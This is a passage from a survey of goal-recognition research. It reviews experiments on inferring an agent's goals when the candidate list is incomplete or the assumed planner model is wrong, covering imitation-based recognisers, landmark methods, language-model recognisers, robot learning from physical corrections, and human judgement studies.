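All these recognisers assume that the agent takes efficient routes. Elhadad and colleagues tested an agent that follows a habit instead, in a version of their grocery scene where the walker prefers to go through the park. Their method, GRAIL, trains one policy per goal by imitation and returns the goal whose policy best predicts the observed actions.

The simulated agent started on the west side of a 9-by-9 grid, with one goal to the northeast and the other to the southeast. It always took a shortest route, going north first to reach the northeastern goal and east first to reach the southeastern one. GRAIL learned from seven journeys to each goal, and the researchers tested it on three others.

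They measured the results by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect recogniser. With 20 to 40% of each journey visible, all three versions of GRAIL scored 1.0. The Q-learning recogniser, which was trained on the task without the demonstrations, scored 0.3 to 0.5, no better than guessing. The agent's first move was enough to identify the goal for anyone who knew its habits, but the Q-learning recogniser seems to have been trained mostly on eastward starts for both goals, so an eastward move didn't help it tell them apart.

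Elhadad and colleagues also tried six goals, with two kinds of behaviour. In one test, the agent wasted time by turning around before every action. In the other, it took a shortest route without wasted turns. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three versions of GRAIL.

| Share of the journey visible | Wasted turns: Q-learning | Wasted turns: GRAIL | Shortest routes: Q-learning | Shortest routes: GRAIL |
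|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.42–0.47 | 0.51 | 0.37–0.58 |
| 20% | 0.51 | 0.63–0.71 | 0.81 | 0.71–0.85 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.77–0.84 | 0.87 | 0.79–0.92 |

GRAIL's advantage is clear when the agent wastes turns and mostly disappears when it doesn't. The tests were small, and the uncertainty is large. With 30% of a wasteful journey visible, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 0.76 for Q-learning and from 0.71 to 0.96 for the best version of GRAIL. With only two goals and 10% of a wasteful journey visible, Q-learning did slightly better than the best version of GRAIL and much better than the other two versions.

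Unlike the other recogniser, GRAIL was trained on journeys by the same agent, with the same habits, that were labelled with their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no observer can get knowledge of the planner from behaviour alone, and these labels supply that knowledge. An observer who knows that seven journeys all led to the grocery can learn how this agent goes to the grocery without knowing why it goes that way. One version of GRAIL infers a reward function for each goal as an intermediate step, but it uses only the resulting policy to recognise goals.

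In a simulation, researchers know the labels because they chose the goals themselves. With real people, someone has to supply the labels. An observer could ask the walkers where they were going, which assumes that their answers are true. Or the observer could label each walk with the place where it ended, which assumes that people end up where they meant to go. The confused walker who arrives at the shop while looking for the office would get the wrong label, and GRAIL would learn from it.

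Elhadad and colleagues list the closed, known set of goals first among GRAIL's limitations. They also note that they used simulated habits and at most six goals.

### Several plans for the same goal

According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, nearly all recent recognisers have been tested on the Ramírez and Geffner problems or a later collection derived from them. Planning programs generated the behaviour in both collections using heuristic search, which is guided by estimates of the remaining distance to the goal. Such programs tend to favour some plans for a goal over others, which can give a benchmark an unintended bias, and an agent that plans differently may behave differently.

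Abdelwahed and colleagues tested Pereira and colleagues' landmark-based recogniser. A landmark is a fact or action that every plan for a goal must include. To build DRAW, for example, an agent must at some point put the R on the A. The recogniser scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the agent has already achieved. It doesn't assume that the agent's plan is optimal, so one might expect it to cope well with different plans.

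In their opening example, the list contained RAW, DRAW, ROW and EAR. They generated five plans for DRAW and randomly removed half the actions from each. The recogniser identified DRAW from only one of the five.

They then generated five plans for every task in the 2009 collection and counted a goal as recognised only if the recogniser succeeded with a required number of those plans. The table shows the resulting precision.

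| Share of the plan visible | At least one of five plans | At least three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| 30% | 78% | 61% | 35% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 54% |
| 70% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

The requirement hardly matters when the whole plan is visible, because every complete plan contains all the landmarks of its goal. If only part of the plan is visible, success depends on which landmarks are in that part.

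The study also reports precision of 81% for a threshold of zero, with 10% of the plan visible. That threshold requires no successes, so the fall from 81% to 13% exaggerates the effect. Accuracy was still 76% under the strictest requirement, but that figure is misleading on its own because it gives credit for every wrong goal rejected.

Abdelwahed and colleagues conclude that the recogniser's earlier results were partly due to planner bias. The experiment supports this less strongly than the table suggests, because passing five tests is harder than passing one. A recogniser that is right 70% of the time, independently on each plan, will be right on all five only 17% of the time. The researchers also removed actions at random from each plan, so some failures may be due to the missing actions rather than the plan itself. Still, a recogniser that usually fails on at least one of five plans for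 spelling the same word has not learned to recognise that goal in general.

### Language models as recognisers

A language model can infer goals without a planning program or demonstrations, but its answers may reflect prior assumptions about which goals are likely. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* tests four models on problems involving blocks, campus activities, deliveries and robots working at a dock. The models received no worked examples (hence "zero-shot"). Each prompt contained a formal description of the environment, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, along with a statement that one of the goals was correct. The model had to score every goal, with the scores adding up to 1, and then explain its answer.

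The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 (OpenAI's frontier model at the time), the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B. The landmark recogniser served as the comparison. An answer counted as accurate if the true goal was among the goals with the highest score. The average list had about 14 goals.

| Recogniser | Accuracy with 10% visible | Accuracy with 100% visible | Goals returned, 10% and 100% | Precision, 10% and 100% |
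|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 98.8% | 1.3 and 1.2 | 39% and 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% | 4.9 and 1.3 | 28% and 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% | 4.6 and 1.3 | 15% and 66% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% | 4.1 and 1.8 | 16% and 32% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 24.5% | 0.1 and 0.3 | 3% and 24% |

GPT-OSS-20B appears to beat the landmark recogniser when little of the plan is visible because it returns almost five goals at a time, but its precision is lower. Once the whole plan is visible, it returns about as few goals as the landmark recogniser and is right nearly as often. Qwen scores low partly because it often produced empty output.

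The study infers from GPT-4o's flat accuracy that the model relies on prior expectations and fails to use the additional actions. The number of goals it returned suggests that it does use them a little. In the blocks problems with 10% of the plan visible, GPT-4o returned 5.3 of about 20 goals, and these included the true goal 43.5% of the time, compared with about 26% for five goals picked at random. With the whole plan visible, it returned only 2.0 goals, and these included the true goal 41.3% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. A model that ignored the actions would have lost accuracy as it returned fewer goals. GPT-4o still made poor use of complete plans from which the landmark recogniser could always identify the goal.

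The campus problems show even more clearly why accuracy should be read alongside the number of goals returned. GPT-4o scored 100% with only 10% of the plan visible, which the study attributes to knowledge of the world. But the list had only two goals, and GPT-4o returned 1.9 of them on average. Its precision was 53%, close to that of a coin toss.

GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.4 clearly use the actions, because their accuracy and precision are much higher with complete plans. But GPT-5.4 had trouble with long plans. In the dock problems, where complete plans averaged 52 actions, it was right 54% of the time, compared with 93% for both GPT-OSS-20B and the landmark recogniser.

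The models' explanations are weak evidence of how they reached their scores, because the prompt asked for the scores first. The explanations and scores sometimes conflict. In one problem, the only observed action was putting down block D. GPT-4o wrote that no listed goal mentioned D, although several did, and gave every goal the same score. It also tended to favour the first goal on the list, a bias unrelated to the agent's actions or to knowledge of the world.

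Two features of the design make it hard to say how much the models relied on expectations. The prompt didn't mention that some actions might be missing between the observed ones. Qwen sometimes called such a sequence impossible and stopped, and GPT-OSS-20B once responded by giving all the goals equal scores. These failures may reflect the instructions more than the models' ability to weigh evidence. The researchers also kept the familiar names of objects and actions. They cite earlier work in which language models became much worse at planning when the names were disguised, and they leave the same test for goal recognition to future work.

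### How the list enters the score

The assumption that the true goal is on the list is built into both the formal problem and the test data. Pereira and colleagues define a solution as a non-empty subset of the list, so "none of these" is not a permitted answer.

A newer test suite keeps this assumption. Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues (2025) built it because researchers were using incompatible tests, and they describe it in *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments*. Each problem has three to nine goals and shows the recogniser between 30 and 100% of a journey, with or without gaps and random errors. The goals can change from one phase to the next, but the recogniser always receives the new list before it sees any behaviour. The suite creates test problems only for the goals on the list, and it covers each of them.

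A high score on these benchmarks is good evidence that a recogniser can distinguish the listed goals when the agent behaves as the recogniser assumes, or as it did in the demonstrations, but it is no evidence that the list is complete. If there were also an L among the blocks, an agent building LED could begin with the same four actions as one building RED or BED. But LED is not on the list, so no test problem includes such an agent, and leaving out that possibility does not lower a recogniser's score.

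A score based only on the top choice also doesn't penalise a recogniser for becoming certain too early. Anschel and Keren therefore check whether the probabilities are calibrated as well, meaning that goals given a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. They report that their method stays calibrated while several goals still fit, whereas some older methods become overconfident.

The method was tested on recordings of real pedestrians at intersections and real vehicles at roundabouts, as well as on simulated robots. It still needs a list of destinations, but here the list can be partly checked against the road layout, because a driver who enters a roundabout nearly always leaves by one of its exits. The layout provides no such check on a list of reasons for the journey.

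## Experiments in which the true goal is missing or the planner model is wrong

Some experiments deliberately leave the true goal out of the candidate goals to test how the observer copes with a goal it has never considered. Others include the true goal but use agents that don't plan the way the observer expects. Most of the experiments described here date from 2015 to 2020 and involve simulated grids or about a dozen volunteers.

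### Pushing a robot arm

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied a robot that carries a cup while a person can push its arm at any time. The robot represents its current estimate of what the person wants as weights on a few features, such as the height of the cup above the table. If the person pushes the arm down, the robot gives more weight to staying near the table and replans the rest of the movement.

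Suppose a person pushes the robot's arm away because it is too close to her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. Her push also happens to move the cup closer to the table, so the robot infers that she wants the cup low. Keeping a full probability distribution over the weights doesn't prevent this mistake, because the weights apply only to features the robot has.

The ordinary learning rule is

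new weights = old weights − α × (features after the push − features before it)

where α sets how much the robot learns from one push. Each feature counts as a cost, so a push that reduces the height raises the weight on height. Bobu and colleagues multiply the change by a number w between 0 and 1, which depends on how well the known features explain the push:

1. Work out how the push changed the features that the robot knows.
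2. Find the gentlest push that would have changed them by the same amount.
3. Compare the two pushes with the formula β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)), where u is the actual push, u\* is the gentlest equivalent and k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push.
4. Convert β̂ into a probability that the push concerned a known feature, using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers know.
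5. Use a w near 1 if that probability is high and near 0 if it is low.

β̂ is an estimate of the β in Boltzmann-rational choice. Suppose there are only two directions, down and sideways, and only the downward part of a push changes the height. A push of 3 units down and 1 sideways has a squared effort of 10. The gentlest equivalent is 3 units straight down, with a squared effort of 9, so β̂ is 1. A push of 1 unit down and 3 sideways also has a squared effort of 10, but its gentlest equivalent has a squared effort of only 1, so β̂ is 0.11. Someone who only wanted the cup lower would hardly push that way. The method therefore relies on an assumption about the planner, that people do not waste effort.

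To calibrate step 4, the researchers asked 12 people to correct the cup's height, its tilt or its distance from the person, with one push per run. They calculated β̂ for robots that knew different subsets of these features, so the same push could be explicable for one robot and inexplicable for another. β̂ was close to 0 for inexplicable pushes and significantly higher on average for explicable ones (p = 0.0017), though it varied widely among the explicable pushes because some people pushed more efficiently than others.

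Twelve people then tested the robot as it learned while moving. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers showed participants the movement to teach, so that everyone had the same objective. Each participant tried both learning rules.

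When the robot lacked the feature, the new rule kept its movement significantly closer to the correct one (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less. The two rules did about equally well when the robot had the feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046), but did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is expected, because a robot that ignores a push about the cup's angle avoids learning something false about the height but still holds the cup at the wrong angle.

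### When nothing the robot knows fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, report the same user study and extend the idea to whole demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm from start to finish. Here the robot has time to update its beliefs about the objective and β together:

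P(objective, β | demonstration) ∝ P(demonstration | objective, β) × P(objective, β)

The robot considers 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. When β is close to 0, every movement is about equally likely under every objective, so a demonstration that only a tiny β can explain leaves the robot's beliefs about the objective almost unchanged. If the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every objective, the robot can reject its whole list of objectives by stopping to ask for clarification.

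Twelve people guided the robot arm from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot's model included three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

| Instruction to the participants | Known feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | The right objective, with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
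| Keep the cup away from your body | No | No clear objective, and the lowest values of β |
| Keep the cup away from your body, from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, "avoid the laptop" with high confidence; from others, no clear objective |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear objective from the demonstration examined singly; the right one from all 12 together |

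In the third test, some people kept the cup away from their own body by a path that also kept it well clear of the laptop. Their demonstrations closely fitted an objective the robot already knew, so it had no sign that anything was missing. Similarly, an observer whose list contains only the shop and the office has no sign that the list is incomplete when the walker sets out for the park.

In the last test, by contrast, the robot had the right objective but the wrong idea of how people would demonstrate it. The best path by the robot's measure goes straight down to the table and then stays just above it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of the person. They also expect such errors to become harder to detect as the robot considers more objectives, because one of them will nearly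 always fit a single demonstration. Only many varied demonstrations could then reveal the problem.

The earlier example of the walker who sits on a park bench for ten minutes shows another limit. With β fixed at 1, the observer's odds for the shop reached about 2,900 to 1. Using the best-fitting β for each goal, about 0.7 for the shop and 0 for the office, is a large improvement and lowers the odds to about 8 to 1. But a β of 0.7 is not obviously a sign of a problem, and a low β describes random behaviour, which sitting still for ten minutes is not. The observer can see the mismatch more clearly by checking the prediction directly, because a shop-bound walker with a β of 0.7 would wait in about 22% of the minutes spent at the park, and this one waited in all of them.

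### Options the person never considered

An observer can have the right list of goals and still be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. A cheaper pack with more peanuts is on the shelf, but the shopper doesn't notice it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

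The error comes from the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which sums over all the options the agent could have chosen. Suppose the robot considers two equally likely preferences. One gives the cheap pack a value of 1 and the flashy pack 0, and the other reverses these values. With β = 1, buying the flashy pack has a probability of 0.27 under the first preference and 0.73 under the second, so the robot now favours the second. But a shopper who saw only the flashy pack would have bought it under either preference, so the odds should have stayed even. After ten such purchases, the robot would favour the wrong preference by about 22,000 to 1.

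Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by how the robot's assumed options differ from the person's real options, and by whether the person could choose the best option in the two sets combined. They simulated people demonstrating routes across four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal. Each person gave the best demonstration available to them. Regret in the table is the return a robot lost by assuming the wrong options instead of the right ones.

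| Class | Options the robot assumed | Was the best option open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | All the real ones and some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some real ones missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | All the real ones and some extra | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some real ones missing and some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every class, so the robot usually behaved just as well despite its error. The average for B3 is high because of a few trials with very high regret. Each class had 24 trials, and the worst B3 trial, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half of that average.

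These disasters can occur when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot considers. In one B3 example, a person had only two routes, both bad, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot did not consider the other bad route but did consider several shorter routes with less lava, so it concluded that the person liked lava and long journeys. The peanut example, which belongs to B2, has the same effect because only one pack was actually available to the shopper.

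The results for A1 and A2 are equal in size and opposite in sign. In both classes the person chooses the same option whichever of the two sets is the real one, so swapping the sets turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is therefore zero if each pair of sets is equally likely to occur either way round. This does not rule out losses for a particular robot that always makes the same error.

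Freedman and colleagues suggest that a designer who is unsure should assume a large set of options, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less. But assuming too many options can still lead to regret. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also allowed for routes that didn't, and the robot's regret was 0.666. Most of the sets were generated at random, so the averages don't show how often people and robots would make each kind of error.

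One advantage of too small a set of options is that the robot may see the person do something outside it. The robot can then detect at once that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe course of action. Freedman and colleagues leave out such cases because they are easy to detect. In the cases they include, the robot could infer the person's preference correctly only if someone told it what the person's real options were.

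### Assuming a bias or learning it

An observer who knows what form a person's bias takes can build it into the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this to infer the preferences of agents who discount hyperbolically in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*.

A simple form of hyperbolic discounting divides a reward by 1 plus the delay. Suppose a walker values a visit to the library at 10 and a visit to the bakery at 6. From home, the library is five steps away and the bakery three, so the discounted values are 1.67 for the library and 1.5 for the bakery, and the walker sets off for the library. Two steps later, the library is three steps away and the bakery one. The values are now 2.5 and 3, so the walker goes into the bakery instead. Exponential discounting cannot produce this reversal, because moving two steps closer to both places multiplies both values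 by the same factor.

An observer who assumes exponential discounting has to treat either the packing or the bun as a mistake. One who assumes hyperbolic discounting can explain both with a single reward function, because the assumed form of the bias leaves only the steepness of the discounting to estimate alongside the rewards. Deciding whether a helper should steer the walker towards the library or the bakery still requires a normative assumption about which of the walker's two preferences counts.

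Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, examine learning the planner from data instead of assuming it. By Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, demonstrations alone cannot be enough, so the observer also needs other information, such as tasks in which the reward is already known. If someone pays the walker to go to the shop and the walker mixes up north and south on the way, the observer can learn from the error how this walker plans. The observer can then apply the learned planner to walks with unknown goals, provided the walker plans private errands in the same way as paid ones. Elhadad and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of information when they trained GRAIL on journeys labelled with their goals.

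Some goal recognisers lose more accuracy than others when they have less information about the agent. *Recognizing the Goals of Uninspectable Agents* compares two systems, PANDA and AToM, on tasks based on the game Minecraft. With perfect knowledge of the agent's internal workings, PANDA was slightly more accurate. With less of that knowledge, PANDA's accuracy fell, while AToM's stayed close to the maximum.

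### Agents that plan only part of the way

A Boltzmann-rational agent knows the value of every action and sometimes picks a bad one. People more often go wrong because they haven't thought far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an agent with this limitation:

1. The agent searches for a way to its goal but stops after examining a limited, random number of states.
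2. It follows the partial plan that leads to a promising state.
3. When the plan runs out, or something unexpected happens, it plans again from where it is.

The observer keeps several guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan, and extends the plans only as new actions arrive. It lowers the weight of guesses that predict the agent's behaviour badly. Because each guess includes a plan, the observer can attribute a run of bad steps to one poor plan, whereas a Boltzmann model has to treat them as separate mistakes.

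One test problem is a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key works only once. In one run, the agent wants the blue gem, which is behind two doors, but it uses its only key on the first door and gets stuck. Recognisers that assume the goal is always achievable can't explain this behaviour, because no plan can reach the blue gem any more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method correctly infers that the blue gem is the goal when the agent opens the first door.

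They also compared the new method's answers with those of eight people, who judged the agent's goal at regular intervals in ten runs through the maze, six of which contained detours or failures. The correlation with the average human judgement was 0.89 for the new method and 0.51 for Bayesian IRL with a Boltzmann-rational agent. In one run, the agent picked up a key and then turned back for another, and both the people and the new method switched from the yellow gem to the blue. The Boltzmann version continued to rate yellow as more likely, because it assigns a fairly high probability to an agent undoing its own steps. This was a small pilot study, and a method that agrees with people can still infer the wrong goal.

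The accuracy results are more mixed. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter and after three quarters of each run. The Boltzmann version received the states in the observed runs beforehand to help with its calculations, an advantage no real observer would have. Without those states, its calculations mostly failed to converge.

| Problem | Goals on the list | Partial plans, after a quarter | Boltzmann, after a quarter | Partial plans, after three quarters | Boltzmann, after three quarters |
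|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Block words | 5 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Computer intrusion | 20 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The new method did better early on in three of the four problems, and the Boltzmann version did better later in all four. The agents either were optimal or used the partial planner with exactly the settings the new method assumed, so this comparison gives little evidence about what happens when the assumed planner is wrong.

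Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested mismatched planner models separately, again measuring accuracy after three quarters of each run. In the maze, accuracy was 0.73 when the agent's settings matched those the method assumed, 0.53 when the agent gave up planning much sooner than assumed, and 0.58 when the agent was Boltzmann-rational. It was 0.79 for five human volunteers, who produced 30 runs each. In the blocks problem, accuracy was 0.87 with matching settings, 0.73 for the volunteers, and 0.43 for agents that judged their progress by a much cruder rule than the method assumed.

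The assumed planner can therefore be somewhat wrong, as long as it still predicts different behaviour for different listed goals. All of these tests also used a finite list of goals, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give as the first limitation of their work. An observer who knows roughly how an agent plans can recognise a listed goal even from a failed attempt, but cannot recognise a goal that is missing from the list.

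### Behaviour that is wasteful for every listed goal

Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, found that Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula can give more confident predictions as an agent's behaviour becomes less rational. In one of their examples, an agent on an 11-by-11 grid sets off towards one of three goals and then walks in circles, repeatedly returning to the same square. The circles add the same cost to every goal, so they are no evidence of which one the agent wants. Yet with β = 0.1, the probability of the leading goal rises from 0.42 on the first visit to the square to 0.48 on the tenth.

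Before the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, each goal has a score of 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)), where Δ is the extra cost of the observed actions. The cause is the 1 in the denominator, which lowers the score considerably when Δ is small but matters less as Δ grows. When Δ grows equally for all the goals, the leading goal therefore gains on the others. Masters and Sardina remove the 1, so the probabilities stay the same when every Δ rises by the same amount.

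They then let β depend on how efficient the agent has been. For each goal, they divide the lowest cost of any plan that reaches it by the lowest cost of such a plan that includes the observed actions, and they use the highest of these ratios as their rationality measure. It equals 1 if the behaviour is optimal for at least one listed goal and falls towards 0 if it is wasteful for all of them. β is this measure raised to a chosen power, so the probabilities become more equal as the waste increases. In the example of the circling agent, with a power of 2, the leading goal's probability falls from 0.98 on the first visit to 0.34 on the tenth, almost the same as the probabilities of the other two goals.

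For the walker on the park bench, the 2010 formula with β = 1 gives the shop a probability of 0.965 when the walker reaches the park and 0.982 after ten minutes of sitting. Masters and Sardina's formula gives 0.98 on arrival and 0.58 after the wait. The minimum cost of a trip to the shop is 4, but it is 14 if the trip includes the wait, so the rationality measure is 4/14 and β is only 0.08.

The new formula is still wrong when the walker arrives at the park. Its confidence in the listed goals starts to fall only when the behaviour becomes wasteful for all of them. This avoids unjustified confidence, but the formula still ranks the goals in the same order as the 2010 formula and can't identify one that isn't listed.

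Inefficient behaviour can also indicate an agent's goal. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* describes experiments by Berkovitz (2018) in which people often recognised a goal quickly and correctly from movements that were far from optimal, and took longer with optimal ones. A formula that gives lower confidence whenever an agent is inefficient may therefore discard evidence that people use.

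Masters and Sardina suggest that an agent may look irrational because it is deceptive, is drunk or has costs that the observer did not expect. One of their examples suggests another possible explanation, which is that the agent's goal is missing from the observer's list. The listed goals are fried eggs, boiled potatoes and chicken soup, and the observer sees the agent heat the oven. Masters and Sardina call this irrational whatever the goal, because it is a wasted action for all three dishes. However, it would be a sensible first step for someone who wanted to bake bread.

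## Studies of people and robots that infer goals without a fixed list

Someone who sees a cook heat an oven can guess that the cook is making bread, even if nobody has listed bread as a possible goal. A recogniser that could do the same would avoid many of the errors that an incomplete list causes. Psychologists have studied how people infer goals by comparing their judgements with the output of Bayesian models, but at first they also gave people a list of candidate goals.

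### People's judgements of marked goals

Baker and colleagues showed 16 volunteers animations of a dot moving through a maze of 17 by 9 squares. Letters marked three possible goals: A at the top right, B at the bottom right, and C in a place that varied. A wall rose from the bottom edge, sometimes with a gap in it. The researchers told the volunteers that each dot was an intelligent alien on its way to a goal. Each animation paused partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each marked goal was.

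Some aliens walked around the wall even though they could have gone through a gap. Just past the wall, their latest steps were equally consistent with heading for A or B, yet people rated A nearly twice as likely as B to be the goal. They seem to have reasoned that an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a whole path and rated what the alien had in mind at an earlier moment. In a third, 23 people saw up to four journeys to a single visible goal and then judged which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues compared all these judgements with four models, which all assume Boltzmann-rational choice but allow different kinds of goal.

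| Goals the model allows | Correlation with people: current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the latest step points to | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the simple rule in the last row did nearly as well as the best model because the two made similar predictions for most of the animations. The rule failed mainly in the mazes with a gap, where the alien's earlier route mattered.

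The third experiment came closest to avoiding a fixed list. When the alien's earlier journeys had all detoured through the same unmarked square, people expected the next journey to do the same. The best model allowed a stop at any square of the maze. But people chose between two routes the researchers had drawn, one of which passed through that square, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have thought of the stop themselves.

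Allowing stops also brings back the problem of too many explanations. Baker and colleagues point out that a long enough series of stops can fit any path exactly. Their model gives goals with stops a lower prior, so a stop becomes probable only if it explains a large or repeated detour.

No single kind of goal matched people's judgements best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains all the behaviour they have seen. They calculated which kind did so in each experiment, and it was always the one that best matched people's judgements. People may therefore adjust their prior over goals to the situation, although the calculation compared only four kinds of prior.

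The correlations measure only how closely the models agree with people. The researchers also gave the models the aliens' movement costs and fitted β to the ratings. In the second experiment, the instructions added that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decide where to go, and the best-fitting β for the changing-goal model was 0.5 instead of 2. Baker and colleagues think the added sentence may have led people to assume the aliens were less reliable, though the task was also harder.

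### Guessing a word without a list

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) let people come up with the candidate goals themselves in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*. They recruited 100 Americans online to watch an agent stacking lettered blocks. Participants typed in any words they thought the agent might be spelling, knowing only that the goal was an English word of three to eight letters. The blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words, depending on the scenario. Participants could add and remove guesses as the tower grew, and a correct guess earned a bonus that shrank with the number of guesses.

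The researchers proposed that people neither check every possible word nor go by the letters alone, but combine quick guesses with inverse planning. Their algorithm works like this:

1. After each action, propose a few words that complete the letters the agent has just stacked, using statistics on which letters follow one another in English.
2. Simulate how an agent with limited planning would build each new word, and calculate how well the word explains all the actions so far.
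3. Update the words kept from earlier steps according to how well they predict the latest action.
4. Draw a small set of words from the old and new ones, favouring those with more weight, and repeat.

The weight of a new word is

P(word) × P(actions | word) / Q(word)

where Q is the probability that the first step would propose the word. Dividing by Q prevents a word from gaining weight merely because it comes to mind easily.

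For example, the agent puts I on top of N and K, and the algorithm proposes PINK. Then the agent puts T on top of P. Someone spelling PINK would have moved the P to the tower instead of covering it, so PINK loses most of its weight. A method that looked only at the letters would keep proposing PINK, because adding P to INK still spells PINK.

The table shows how closely each method's probabilities matched people's guesses. The measure is intersection over union, which is 1 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 0 when they have no word in common.

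| Comparison with people's guesses | Match |
|---|---|
| Other people | 0.44 |
| Proposals combined with inverse planning | 0.33–0.36 |
| Inverse planning over every possible word | 0.31 |
| Proposals alone | 0.30–0.32 |

The version that kept only two words at a time matched people's guesses best, but the differences are small, and the researchers chose the algorithm's settings to fit those same guesses. Scenarios designed to distinguish the methods are better evidence. When the agent's actions made an obvious completion irrational, people and the combined method were considerably more accurate than proposals alone. In a scenario with misleading early moves, people and the combined method both gave too much weight to ATOM and CUSTOM. An observer who weighed every word from the start should avoid this error.

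The experiment therefore supports the idea that people test a few guesses at a time. But the goals were open-ended only within a dictionary that always contained the true word, so neither the participants nor the algorithm had to infer a different kind of goal, such as sorting the blocks by colour.

People's inferences also depended on expectations they had before watching the blocks. The algorithm matched people's inferences poorly when its prior followed word frequency in ordinary text, and better when the researchers made rare words more probable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that people expect a broader range of words in a word game than in everyday language.

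An observer may also have to think of the actions the agent could have taken instead. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) notes that standard tests of inverse planning skip this step and uses a language model to generate the alternatives. The earlier example of the shopper who overlooked the cheaper peanuts shows how a wrong set of alternatives can mislead an observer.

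### Treating every fact as a possible goal

Soon after Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 paper, Pattison and Long's *Domain Independent Goal Recognition* described AUTOGRAPH, a recogniser that works without a supplied list of candidate goals. In AUTOGRAPH, a goal can be any combination of facts the agent could bring about, such as "package 3 is at the warehouse".

Without a fixed list of candidate goals, even an optimal agent's behaviour fits many goals. An optimal agent has always taken a shortest path to its current state, so that state could be its goal. For example, a walker who has taken one step east from (0,0) may have wanted to reach (1,0).

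A problem with 100 facts has about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to track. AUTOGRAPH therefore keeps one probability for each fact and treats the facts as independent:

1. Before the agent acts, give each fact an initial probability based on its role in the environment. A fact that no action requires and no action can undo gets a high probability, because there is little reason to achieve it except for its own sake. "The package is in the truck" gets a low one, because it is usually just a stage in a delivery.
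2. After each action, estimate how far the agent is from each fact. Raise the probability of facts that are now closer and set it to zero for those that are farther away, with some exceptions for facts that the agent may reach by way of others.
3. Return the most probable facts that can be true together.

Pattison and Long tested the program on five standard planning problems, with every action visible. Halfway through a plan, its average precision was 0.46 and its recall 0.33. By the end of the plan, these had risen to 0.70 and 0.85. In one problem, the program often listed the final positions of trucks as goals, because the trucks stopped moving after the last delivery.

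They also tried combining the initial probabilities with the final state, without the updates from the agent's actions. This did at least as well as the full method in four of the five problems, and in one it raised precision by 50%. Most of the program's success at the end of a plan therefore came from the final state and from Pattison and Long's rules about which facts make likely goals. They call the initial probabilities somewhat arbitrary, though early tests suggested the exact values made little difference.

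AUTOGRAPH also restricts goals to sets of facts that hold at the end. If a walker wants to pass through the park on the way to the shop, the program can therefore express only part of that goal.

### Lists that change

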